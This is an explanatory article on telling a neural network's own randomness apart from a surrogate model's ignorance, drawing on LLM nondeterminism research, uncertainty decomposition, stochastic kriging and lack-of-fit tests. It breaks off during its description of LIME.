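# Separating a model's own randomness from a surrogate's ignorance in interpretability

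## What the uncertainty in a probabilistic explanation is made of

A neural network's behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training process sets. People can learn very little about what the network will do by reading them. Interpretability research tries to make networks understandable. One of its common tools is the surrogate, a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate a network, or part of one, in order to explain or predict its behavior. Examples include a short decision tree that reproduces a credit-scoring network's approvals and a linear formula that approximates a network near one input.

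Engineers use "surrogate" in a related sense. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) apply it to a fast emulator that replaces a computationally demanding simulation, for example of air flow. They distinguish this from the simplified proxy that people use to explain a machine-learning model. The proxy has to be simple enough for a person to follow, whereas an emulator may be as opaque as the simulation it replaces. But researchers fit both to a limited number of runs of a more complicated system, and both go wrong in the same ways.

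Many surrogates give probabilities instead of single predictions. For example, a surrogate for a chatbot might take a description of a prompt and return a 2% probability of a harmful answer. A surrogate is a probabilistic explanation when it outputs a probability distribution over what the network will do.

That 2% chance of a harmful answer can come from the network. A chatbot may answer the same prompt safely 49 times and harmfully once. This variation in behavior when exactly the same input runs again is the network's own randomness. But the 2% can also come from the surrogate. The chatbot may always answer a few prompts harmfully and the others safely, while the surrogate can't tell the prompts apart. The surrogate's ignorance is everything that makes its prediction differ from the network's true output distribution.

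If the 2% chance of failure comes from the network's own randomness, a better surrogate won't make the prediction more certain, and the main concern is how many times the network runs. If it comes from the surrogate's ignorance, the network fails far more than 2% of the time on some inputs, and a better surrogate might identify them.

### Where a language model's randomness enters

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, divide the production of each token into two stages. In the forward pass, the tokens so far go through the network's layers, and out comes one raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

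pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

In principle, the forward pass is a deterministic calculation that gives the same probabilities every time if the weights, tokens and numerical conditions are fixed. Some training methods add random noise to the layers, but operators switch this off when the model is in use. Randomness then comes from the decoder, if it samples from the probabilities.

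Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which the softmax at temperature 1 turns into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A greedy decoder always takes the most likely token, so the agent looks up the order on every run. A sampling decoder picks each token at random with its given probability, so the agent denies the request about once in 52 runs. The chance of a denial falls to 0.001 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 0.079 at temperature 2. The weights are the same at all three temperatures, so a model's own randomness is a property of the network together with its decoding settings, and a surrogate fitted at one temperature describes a different system from one fitted at another.

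The number that the decoder draws comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that starts from a value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore write the agent's output Y in two ways. If the generator's state is not fixed, Y is a draw from a distribution, Y ~ D(P(· | S)), where S is the agent's current state, P the model's token probabilities and D the decoding procedure. If the generator's state R is also fixed, Y is a function with a single output, Y = D(P(· | S), R).

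Small differences grow because each token becomes part of the context for the next. The effect is stronger in an agent, where software turns the text into an action, such as a database query, and adds the result to the context. Agents also vary for reasons outside the model. A web page may have changed since yesterday, or a search may have returned a different document. A run with a different search result has a different input, even if the user typed the same thing, so the resulting variation should not be attributed to the network.

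### Different answers at temperature zero

As the temperature approaches zero, the softmax concentrates all the probability on the highest-scoring token. Software that accepts a temperature of exactly zero generally switches to greedy decoding, which doesn't draw a random number. A model's own randomness should therefore disappear at this setting, and many people who evaluate models have assumed that it does.

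Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) tested the assumption by giving Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, which begins Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

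The root cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. He found that multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor gave identical results down to the last bit, and that a typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. He concluded that a popular explanation, in which the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of the additions, is mostly wrong.

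The order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles together. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a batch, and its low-level programs (kernels) split up their sums differently for small and large batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get slightly different scores, and if the top two tokens are nearly tied, their ranking can change. He rewrote the kernels to add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical.

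Later work supports this account and adds to it. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also identifies batch-dependent order of addition as a central source of variation, and notes that the unordered additions in the popular explanation do occur but are uncommon during text generation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so that no others shared the batch. Answers could still diverge, because servers store and reuse their work on prompt openings they have already processed, which changes how many tokens the next forward pass handles at once. Hardware also affects the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In the common 16-bit number format BF16, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied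 by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

Order-preserving kernels can remove this variation, but they are slower. In He's test on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to process a batch of work that took the standard software 26. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the method, but *LLM-42* (2026) reports that deterministic operation is still largely confined to debugging and verification. Anyone who studies a deployed model should therefore expect some variation at temperature zero.

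In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's token probabilities, rather than its text, vary when the same prompt is run repeatedly. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts, on four models and four kinds of processor, and recorded the ten most likely tokens at every step. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01% between their highest and lowest values, and about 1% moved by as much as 5%. The 90% figure understates the variation among the more probable tokens, because roughly the same share of the candidates had probabilities below 0.1, and the softmax damps disturbances near 0 and 1. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably. At ordinary temperatures, this variation is still small compared with the randomness of sampling, but it misleads people at temperature zero, where they expect no variation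 at all.

### What counts as the input

"Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" points out that the same server can correctly be described as deterministic or random, depending on what counts as its input. The same full set of requests always produces the same outputs. But one user's input doesn't include the other users' requests, which also affect the outputs, so that user can get different answers to the same request.

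Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing being predicted, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

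The distinction between the two is less firm than the example suggests. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an article on structural reliability, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric if not. They hold that the terms have a clear meaning only "within the confines of a model of analysis", and that what is aleatoric in one model may be epistemic in another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of objects that overlap when the data contain one measurement of each object, so that the class looks random in the region of overlap. Adding a second measurement separates the classes cleanly.

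How random a language model's answers appear depends on how much is known about the setup. If the input is described only as "a question about chemistry", the answers vary enormously, mainly because the questions differ. If the exact prompt is known, the remaining variation comes from sampling and the server's numerical effects. Fixing the seed removes the variation from sampling, and fixing the batch, hardware and software as well removes the rest. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out that enough detail about the throw would determine the result of a die roll, whereas radioactive decay, under standard quantum mechanics, is random however much anyone knows. Pseudo-random sampling is like the die roll, since knowing the seed and the rest of the setup would determine the result.

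Some researchers have concluded from difficulties like this that the distinction should be dropped. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) describes an ongoing dispute in which one side doubts that the two categories mean anything and another blames particular mathematical frameworks. The problem is milder for surrogates of networks, because there is a natural place to draw the line. The input should contain what people can know or control when they use the network. A user does not choose the seed or the other users' requests, and a developer who wants to predict next month's failures cannot foresee them. So the input is the exact sequence of tokens that the network receives, together with the decoding settings. The seed and the state of the server stay outside it, and the variation they cause counts as the network's own randomness. An engineer replaying one recorded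 failure has good reason to include the seed in the input, and for that engineer the failure was bound to happen.

### Two parts of ignorance

With the input settled, the network has a true output distribution p(· | x) for each input x. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare such a distribution with the best prediction that any model of the chosen type could make, and with the prediction of the fitted model. For a surrogate, the gap between the network's distribution and the best available prediction is misspecification, which remains even with unlimited data because the surrogate's form or its description of the input is too simple. A surrogate that receives only a prompt's length and topic cannot predict a network that reacts to one particular phrase, however many prompts it is fitted on. The gap between the best available prediction and the fitted one is estimation error, which comes from fitting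 on finitely many queries and shrinks with more of them. If a network fails 2% of the time but 3 of the 100 queries happen to fail, a simple surrogate will estimate the rate at 3%.

Reducing one of these tends to raise the other. A richer description of the prompt may let the surrogate follow the network more closely, but it also adds more to fit, so the same number of queries determines the fit less precisely. Haußmann and colleagues list a further contribution from the fitting process itself, since two fits to the same data can give different results when they start from different random values. This contribution shrinks as the data and the fitting improve, and can be grouped with estimation error.

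Even unlimited queries reduce estimation error only if they cover the inputs on which people intend to rely on the surrogate. Young (2026) constructs a case in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* where labels are fair coin flips in one region of inputs and equal a hidden bit in a second. If all the training data come from the first region, no amount of data reveals the bit, though a single observation from the second region would. If a small share η of the data comes from the second region, the number of samples needed to learn the bit grows like 1/η. Similarly, suppose a surrogate for a chatbot is fitted on everyday conversations, but the chatbot behaves differently when a rare phrase appears. A million more conversations without the phrase would not reveal this difference, but one prompt containing it might.

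### Two identities

Two short equations separate own randomness from ignorance. Let Y be 1 if the network's answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let X be the input. The law of total variance reads:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

The total variance equals the average variance within inputs plus the variance between the inputs' means. The within-input term is the variance across repeated runs on one prompt, averaged over prompts, and it comes from the network's own randomness. The between-input term measures how much the failure rate differs from prompt to prompt. It reflects the surrogate's ignorance when the surrogate treats all these prompts as the same.

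Haußmann and colleagues use the same law with the fitted model's parameters in place of X. The between term then measures how much a prediction varies across the plausible parameter values. This variation can be much smaller than the surrogate's real ignorance, because with enough data the plausible values give nearly the same prediction, even if the model is of the wrong type and all of the values are wrong.

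The other identity concerns scores. A standard way to grade a probabilistic prediction is the logarithmic score. If the surrogate gave probability q(y) to the outcome y that occurred, it pays −log₂ q(y) bits, so an outcome it had rated at one half costs 1 bit and an outcome it had rated at 2% costs 5.6. The average cost when outcomes follow the network's true distribution p is the cross-entropy, and it splits as follows:

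−Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) + Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

The cross-entropy equals the network's entropy plus the divergence of the surrogate from the network. This follows from writing log₂ q(y) in the cross-entropy as log₂ p(y) − log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the surrogate's distribution matches the network's exactly. The entropy depends only on the network and is therefore the lowest cross-entropy any surrogate can achieve.

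Alamri and colleagues show that the same kind of split holds for every strictly proper score, meaning one where only the true distribution earns the best expected result. They credit earlier work by Kull and Flach for interpreting one term as irreducible and the other as reducible. Squared error is a strictly proper score, and its expected value for a failure rate p and a prediction q is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². If q is the average failure rate over all inputs, averaging this expression over the inputs gives the law of total variance, so the two identities are the same split applied to different scores.

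An ordinary evaluation, however, produces only the left-hand side. The evaluator runs each input once, grades the surrogate and averages the grades, and that average alone doesn't show how much each term contributes.

### A thousand prompts

A surrogate that gives "harmful with probability 0.02" for each of 1,000 prompts could be describing either of two networks. Network A produces a harmful output 2% of the time on every prompt. Network B always produces one on 20 of the prompts and never does on the other 980.

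In a single pass over the prompts, A gives about 20 harmful answers, give or take four or five, and B gives exactly 20. The surrogate's penalty is 5.64 bits for each harmful answer and 0.029 for each harmless one, so its expected score is 0.141 bits per prompt on both networks. The scores match because the surrogate gives the same number for every prompt, so its expected score depends only on the overall failure rate, which is equal for the two networks.

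On A, the surrogate is exactly right about every prompt, so the divergence is zero and all 0.141 bits of the score are own randomness. All 0.141 bits are ignorance on B, because the network has no randomness and the surrogate is slightly wrong about 980 prompts and badly wrong about 20. The table adds a network C, which fails half the time on 40 prompts and never on the remaining 960, to show how the identities behave in a mixed case.

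| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Variance within prompts | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Variance between prompts | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0096 |
| Surrogate's score (bits per prompt) | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Network's entropy | 0.141 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Surrogate's divergence | 0 | 0.141 | 0.101 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 50 tries | 64% | 2% | 4% |

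About half of the uncertainty about C comes from the network's own randomness when measured by variance, compared with 28% when measured by entropy. Both figures are valid because squared error and the logarithmic score penalize the same errors differently. A statement such as "a third of the uncertainty is aleatoric" therefore means little unless its author names the measure.

The last row of the table is where the difference starts to matter for safety. Suppose that users, or an attacker, try every prompt 50 times. On A the chance that a given prompt never fails is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so some 64% of the prompts have produced a harmful answer at least once. On B it is still the same 20 prompts, 2% of the total. The remedies differ as well. A filter that blocks those 20 prompts makes B perfectly safe on this set, while blocking any 20 prompts on A removes a fiftieth of the failures. Asking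 again after a harmful answer usually helps on A and never helps on B. (Real networks tend to lie somewhere between the two, and uneven failure rates raise problems of their own in safety tests.)

B also shows why a larger test doesn't fix misspecification. With a million prompts in the same proportions, the surrogate's best single number would still be 0.02 and its score would still be 0.141 bits. The surrogate lacks a description that picks out the bad prompts. If all 20 contained a phrase that the other 980 did not, a surrogate that used the phrase could reduce its score on B to zero, but no such phrase exists for A. Estimation error adds to the score and is small here. If an unlucky sample led a surrogate to predict 3%, its score would be about 0.003 bits per prompt worse on both A and B.

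### Running the same input again

People who study natural systems often can't tell randomness from their own ignorance. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, and engineers know its statistics only from historical records, so their model of the randomness is uncertain and improves as records accumulate. But if two days that look alike in the records had very different gusts, no one can repeat the weather to check whether the difference was due to chance or to something the instruments missed.

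With a network, anyone who has access can send the same prompt again. Two runs per prompt are enough to distinguish the networks in the example, because the two answers disagree on about 39 of the 1,000 prompts for A and never for B. Repeated runs on the same input are called replicates, and researchers who study random computer simulations have worked out how many to run and on which inputs.

Often a single forward pass is enough. It computes a probability for every possible next token before the decoder draws one, and whoever runs the model can record these probabilities, as Fu and colleagues did. If the behavior in question depends on one token, such as a "yes" or a "no", the probabilities give p(· | x) up to the small numerical variation they measured. Fifty replicates are a poor substitute because, at a true failure rate of 2%, they show no failures more than a third of the time.

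The probability of longer behavior is harder to compute. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with 50,000 possible tokens at each step, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of only 20 tokens. The model's probability for any one continuation is easy to compute because it is the product of the token probabilities. But the probability that an answer is harmful is a sum over all harmful answers, which are too many to list, so researchers have to run the prompt many times and count the harmful ones.

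## Emulators of random computer simulations

The routine use of replicates to separate randomness from ignorance comes from statisticians who build emulators of computer simulations. Early emulators imitated deterministic simulations from the physical sciences. Simulations with built-in randomness have since become common in biology, management and the social sciences. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (Baker, Barbillon and colleagues, 2020) reviews the statistical methods for handling them.

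Suppose a hospital simulates its emergency department to learn how the average wait depends on staffing. Each run draws random patient arrivals, so two runs at the same staffing level give different waits. The hospital can do only a limited number of runs, so it fits an emulator to them and uses it to predict the wait at staffing levels it hasn't simulated. Some of the error in those predictions comes from the random arrivals, and some from the gaps between the staffing levels it tried.

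### Stochastic kriging

Kriging, a method with roots in mining geology, predicts a quantity at a new point from measurements at nearby points. Ankenman, Nelson and Staum (2010), in *Stochastic Kriging for Simulation Metamodeling*, extended it to random simulations. The method treats the output of run j at input x as a sum of three terms:

Yⱼ(x) = t(x) + M(x) + εⱼ(x)

Here t(x) is a trend, often a constant. M(x) is the difference between the trend and the simulation's true average output at x, and εⱼ(x) is the noise in that particular run. The average wait at a given staffing level is a fixed number, so M is uncertain only because the hospital doesn't know that number. Ankenman and colleagues call this uncertainty extrinsic and the uncertainty from the noise intrinsic. The intrinsic uncertainty remains however well the hospital knows the average.

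To quantify the extrinsic part, the method treats M as a Gaussian process. Before any runs, the modeler's beliefs about M at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The covariance k(x, x′) is large for nearby inputs and small for distant ones. A common choice is k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−(x − x′)²/d), where τ² sets how far M tends to stray from the trend and d sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

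The modeler then picks n inputs and runs the simulation aᵢ times at the i-th one, with a fresh random seed each time. The trend and M are the same in all of these runs, so any differences between their outputs are noise. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, describe replication as "a pure look at noise". From the replicates yᵢⱼ at each input, the modeler computes their average ȳᵢ and their variance:

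σ̂ᵢ² = Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (aᵢ − 1)

Averaging aᵢ independent runs divides the noise variance by aᵢ, so the noise left in ȳᵢ has an estimated variance of σ̂ᵢ²/aᵢ. For a known trend, the predicted average output at any input x and the variance of that prediction are:

μ(x) = t(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + S)⁻¹ (ȳ − t)

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + S)⁻¹ k(x)

K is the matrix of covariances between the tried inputs, and k(x) is the list of covariances between x and each of them. S is a diagonal matrix with entries σ̂ᵢ²/aᵢ, so inputs with noisy averages get less weight. The variance v(x) measures uncertainty about the average output. To predict a single new run, the modeler has to add the noise variance at x to v(x).

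When only one input has been tried, the formulas reduce to simple arithmetic. Suppose the trend is a 10-minute wait, τ² is 4 and the noise variance is 16. Four runs at one staffing level average 14 minutes. The noise variance of that average is 16/4 = 4, which equals τ², so the prediction is halfway between the trend and the data, at 12 minutes, with variance 2. If 16 runs had given the same average, the prediction would be 13.2 minutes with variance 0.8. More runs would bring the variance of the predicted average toward zero, but the variance of a single run's wait would still be 16.

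This method needs good estimates of the noise. With normally distributed noise, a standard deviation estimated from *a* replicates is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√(2(*a* − 1)), which is 35% for five runs and 24% for ten. Gramacy's textbook chapter *Heteroskedasticity* reports that Ankenman and colleagues recommend at least ten replicates at every input, and warns that this can be prohibitive. Replicates also give no noise estimate at untried inputs, so Ankenman and colleagues suggest fitting a second Gaussian process to the estimated variances. Later methods fit the average and the noise together, which uses runs at neighboring inputs to help estimate the noise and removes the need for a minimum number of replicates.

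Assuming the same noise level everywhere is simpler, but it can distort the predicted average as well as the error bars. *Heteroskedasticity* shows this with acceleration measurements from a motorcycle crash experiment, which have little noise before the impact and a lot after it. A Gaussian process with a single noise level gives error bars of the wrong width and a curve that wiggles before the impact, when almost nothing happens. Gramacy suggests that the model may have fitted some of the later noise as signal.

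### Testing whether the surrogate fits

The lack-of-fit test, an older use of replicates, checks whether a surrogate's form is too simple for the data. Suppose a simulation runs twice at each of three inputs. Input 0 gives outputs of 1 and 3, input 1 gives 5 and 7, and input 2 gives 1 and 3. The best-fitting straight line for these six points is flat, at a height of 3.33.

The squared distances from the points to the line add up to 27.33. Part of this is noise that no surrogate could remove, because a surrogate gives one prediction per input and the two runs at each input differ. The averages at the three inputs are 2, 6 and 2, and each of the six runs is 1 away from its input's average, so this noise, called "pure error", adds up to 6. The remaining 21.33 is lack of fit, the squared distances from the averages to the line, counted once for each run. The split is the sample version of the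 law of total variance, applied to the errors.

| | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors around the line | 27.33 | 4 | 6.83 |
| Pure error | 6.00 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Lack of fit | 21.33 | 1 | 21.33 |

The degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information behind each sum. Six runs minus three averages leave 3 for pure error, and three averages minus the line's two coefficients leave 1 for lack of fit. If the line were the right form, the mean squares for lack of fit and pure error would both estimate the noise variance, and their ratio F would usually be near 1. Here F is 21.33/2 = 10.67. With 1 and 3 degrees of freedom, noise alone produces an F above about 10.13 only 5% of the time, so the test narrowly rejects the line at the usual 5% threshold.

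The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, explains the test as comparing two estimates of the noise's standard deviation, one from the model's errors and one from the replicates. In the example these are 2.61 and 1.41. Estimating the noise variance from the line's errors alone would give 6.83, more than three times the 2.00 from the replicates. The curve 2 + 8x − 4x², which has one more coefficient than the line, passes through all three averages and leaves only the pure error.

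A surrogate that passes the test may still be wrong. If the middle outputs had been 4 and 6, the line would miss the middle average by 2, but F would be only 6. Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* describes such a result as not enough evidence to conclude that there is lack of fit. With enough runs, however, the test rejects any surrogate that is even slightly wrong, so the size of the misfit is then more informative than whether the surrogate passes. Ten runs per input with the original averages and noise would already give an F of about 53.

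The replicates must also be independent. If the operator forgets to change the seed, the repeated runs are identical, the pure error is zero, and all of the simulation's noise is counted as lack of fit.

### Simulations without randomness

Many emulators of deterministic simulations also include a noise term, which modelers call the nugget. Pepelyshev (2010), in *The role of the nugget term in the Gaussian process method*, considers the nugget natural for random simulations. Deterministic simulations formally have no nugget, but modelers may add one artificially, for example to stabilize the matrix calculations.

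Gramacy and Lee (2010), in *Cases for the nugget in modeling computer experiments*, argue that modelers should estimate a nugget (a noise term) even when the simulation has no noise. In one experiment they emulated a sine wave with a small, narrow dip, using ten randomly placed inputs, and repeated this 100 times. Without a nugget, the emulator's 90% intervals often covered far less than 90% of the curve, and in one case only 6.5%. With a nugget, average coverage was close to 90%. The curve violates the standard Gaussian process assumption that a function is equally wiggly everywhere. The nugget widened the intervals enough to compensate, but its fitted value reflected only this misfit, since the curve had no noise.

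Gramacy and Lee also describe a program that seeds its random number generator with its own input and adds the resulting draw to a smooth function. Repeating an input always gives the same output, so replicates show no noise, but the output jumps unpredictably between neighboring inputs. Gramacy and Lee recommend smoothing over the jumps. Strictly, the jumps count as the surrogate's ignorance, because the input determines the output. In practice no ordinary surrogate could learn them, so identical replicates don't guarantee that a better surrogate can be found.

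Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study from NVIDIA, give the fitted noise a more accurate name. They train neural networks to replace engineering simulations, such as the air flow over a car. One of their surrogates uses a Gaussian process to produce its output, and its predicted variance has two parts:

σ²_pred(x) = σ²_epi(x) + σ²_res(x)

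The epistemic part σ²_epi is the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the function. The residual part σ²_res comes from a small network that learns the typical size of the remaining errors. Tangsali and colleagues accept that the residual part can be aleatoric when repeated observations at a fixed input vary, but their simulations are deterministic, so they call it model-discrepancy variance.

What the residual part is called matters because it makes up most of the uncertainty. On car shapes of the type used in training, the epistemic standard deviation was about 9.6% of the total, or roughly 1% of the variance. Anyone who read the residual part as randomness would conclude that about 99% of the variance was irreducible, although none of it came from randomness in the simulation. Leaving the residual part out would also be a mistake. With it, the surrogate's nominal 95% intervals covered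 90% of the true values. Intervals from two other methods, which measured only disagreement between versions of a network, covered 51% and 68% before recalibration.

### Noise estimated from a surrogate's errors

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a workflow for explaining simulations through surrogates, partly to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the simulation's own randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the surrogate's limited information about the simulation. Saves and colleagues test it on Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, where agents on a grid move to a random empty cell whenever too many of their neighbors are of a different type. They ran the model five times at each of 200 settings of five inputs, including population density and the agents' intolerance.

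One output was whether the agents stopped moving within 1,000 steps. They did in 546 of the 1,000 runs, which gives a total variance of 0.248. At 184 of the 200 settings, all five runs gave the same result, and the variance between runs at the same setting averaged about 0.02. The simulation's own randomness therefore accounted for about 8% of the total variance, and the other 92% came from differences between settings, which a surrogate could in principle learn.

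When Saves and colleagues map the uncertainty across the inputs, however, they estimate the aleatoric part from the surrogate's errors. The surrogate is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each train on a random sample of the data, and they use the disagreement between the trees as the epistemic part. For the aleatoric part, they compute the absolute error on each data point using only the trees that did not train on it. They then train a second forest to predict these errors from the inputs.

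These errors contain misfit as well as noise. Squared errors add the two together, as they do for failure rates, and absolute errors mix them similarly. In the straight-line example, the average squared error is 8.11 at the middle input and 2.78 at each end. Noise, measured as the runs' average squared distance from their own mean, accounts for 1 at all three inputs, and the rest is misfit. A second model trained on the line's errors would estimate almost three times as much noise in the middle as at the ends, although the noise is the same everywhere.

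The amount of misfit in the forest's estimate depends on whether the trees leave out single runs or whole settings. If they leave out a single run, each of the other four replicates at that setting has about a 63% chance of being in a given tree's sample, so the chance that at least one is there is about 98%. A fully grown tree can then reproduce the average of the replicates in its sample, and the error is mostly noise. If the trees leave out all five runs at a setting together, or train on averages, they have to predict that setting from its neighbors, so the error also includes misfit.

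Estimating noise from errors is therefore reasonable where the surrogate is flexible and the inputs are sampled densely relative to how fast the output changes. It is least reliable near tipping points. Saves and colleagues find that total uncertainty about whether the agents settle peaks around a critical level of intolerance. They attribute the peak to the simulation's instability and to the difficulty of fitting an abrupt change. The forest's errors can't be used to separate these two contributions, but the variance between replicates at settings near the peak could. Saves and colleagues also add the two variances together because they take the sources to be independent. If the errors include misfit, some of that misfit may be counted twice.

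Saves and colleagues also emulate a simulation of a hybrid-electric aircraft's fuel use, with a different kind of surrogate. After fitting the surrogate to 300 simulated designs, they found a typical error of 1.42% on 700 others. Applying the method here would mean training a second model on those errors and treating its predictions as aleatoric uncertainty, even though the simulation has no randomness.

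Saves and colleagues fitted 16 kinds of surrogate to the segregation model and compared which inputs each one relied on. The surrogates fell into two groups with different patterns of input importance. They conclude that most explanations drawn from the surrogates describe the surrogate more than the segregation model. Repeated runs of the segregation model would not show which group is right, because they measure only the model's noise.

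### Repeats or new inputs

Repeating runs at the same input leaves fewer runs for new inputs. The 1,000 runs of the segregation model took about a day and a half, with single runs lasting from 3 seconds to 30 minutes. Saves and colleagues' computing budget limited them to five replicates per setting. Ten replicates would have doubled the time or halved the number of settings.

The best split between new inputs and repeated runs depends on what the modeler wants to know. For estimating the average output over a population of inputs, running each input once is best. If N runs are divided among randomly chosen inputs, with a runs each, the variance of the estimated average is (aB + W)/N, where B is the variance in mean output between inputs and W is the noise variance within them. This is smallest when a is 1. If B and W are equal, five runs per input give three times the variance of one run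 per input for the same N.

To separate noise from the emulator's misfit, the modeler must run the simulation at least twice at some inputs. If an overall noise level is enough, two runs per input are efficient because the modeler can pool the pairs. When the noise is similar everywhere, a hundred such pairs give a standard deviation accurate to about 7%. Estimating the noise at one particular input takes many more runs at that input.

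Binois and colleagues study a third aim, an emulator that is accurate across the whole range of inputs. They choose each new run to minimize the variance v(x) averaged over all inputs. A run at a new input provides information about a neighborhood that the emulator has not yet covered, but a single noisy run provides little. A repeat makes an existing average more precise. Binois and colleagues prove that the next run should be a repeat if the noise variance at every possible input is above a threshold, which varies with the input and depends on the assumed covariance and the runs so far.

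In their illustration, the simulation has already run at five inputs, and they compare two noise patterns that agree at those inputs but differ elsewhere. The best sixth run repeats one of the five inputs under the noisier pattern but uses a new input under the quieter one. Choosing one run at a time overlooks the fact that a new input can also be repeated later. Their algorithm therefore compares short sequences of future runs before choosing the next one.

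Repeats also make the emulator faster to fit. The computing time for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, but the calculation can replace the repeated runs at each input with their average and a summary of their spread without changing the result. In an example from *Heteroskedasticity* with 100 inputs and up to 50 runs at each, this cut the fitting time from 163 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

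Repeating runs at inputs already tried can't remove all the uncertainty about an untried input. In the hospital example, if M at a second staffing level has a correlation of 0.5 with M at the first, the variance of the predicted average at the second level is 4 before any runs. Four runs at the first level reduce it to 3.5 and 16 runs reduce it to 3.2, but even unlimited runs would leave it at 3. This limit depends on the assumed correlation, which can't be checked with repeats at a single input. The lack-of-fit test also can't detect errors at untried inputs. For example, the curve through the averages 2, 6 and 2 predicts 5 at an input of 1.5, but the data would look the same if the true average there were 50.

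Model-discrepancy variance doesn't solve this problem, because the surrogate learns it from errors on the training inputs. Tangsali and colleagues trained on cars with sloping rear ends and tested on estate cars. The typical error in predicted pressure rose by 23.5%, while the predicted standard deviation rose by only 3.9%. In a second study, on air flow around wing sections, they rescaled the uncertainty to match the errors at angles within the training range. Outside that range, the errors were then more than four times as large as predicted.

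Emulators predict the outputs of untried inputs by assuming that similar inputs give similar outputs. Similarity has an obvious meaning for staffing levels, but whoever builds a surrogate for prompts has to choose how to measure it, and a network may respond very differently to two prompts that are close on that measure.

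## Local linear explanations with error bars

Choosing a similarity measure is easier when a surrogate explains only one output, because its builder can compare the input with altered copies. Two widely used explanation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, work this way.

Suppose a bank's classifier gives a loan applicant a 70% chance of default, and the bank wants to know which details of the application mattered. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the application, called perturbations. A list z of ones and zeros records which of the original details, or features, each copy keeps. (For an image, the features are patches of pixels, and LIME blacks some of them out.) LIME sends the copies to the classifier f and finds the coefficients φ of a linear formula that minimize the weighted squared error:

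Σ [f(z) − φ·z]² π(z)

The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. The coefficient φᵢ then serves as the importance of feature i.

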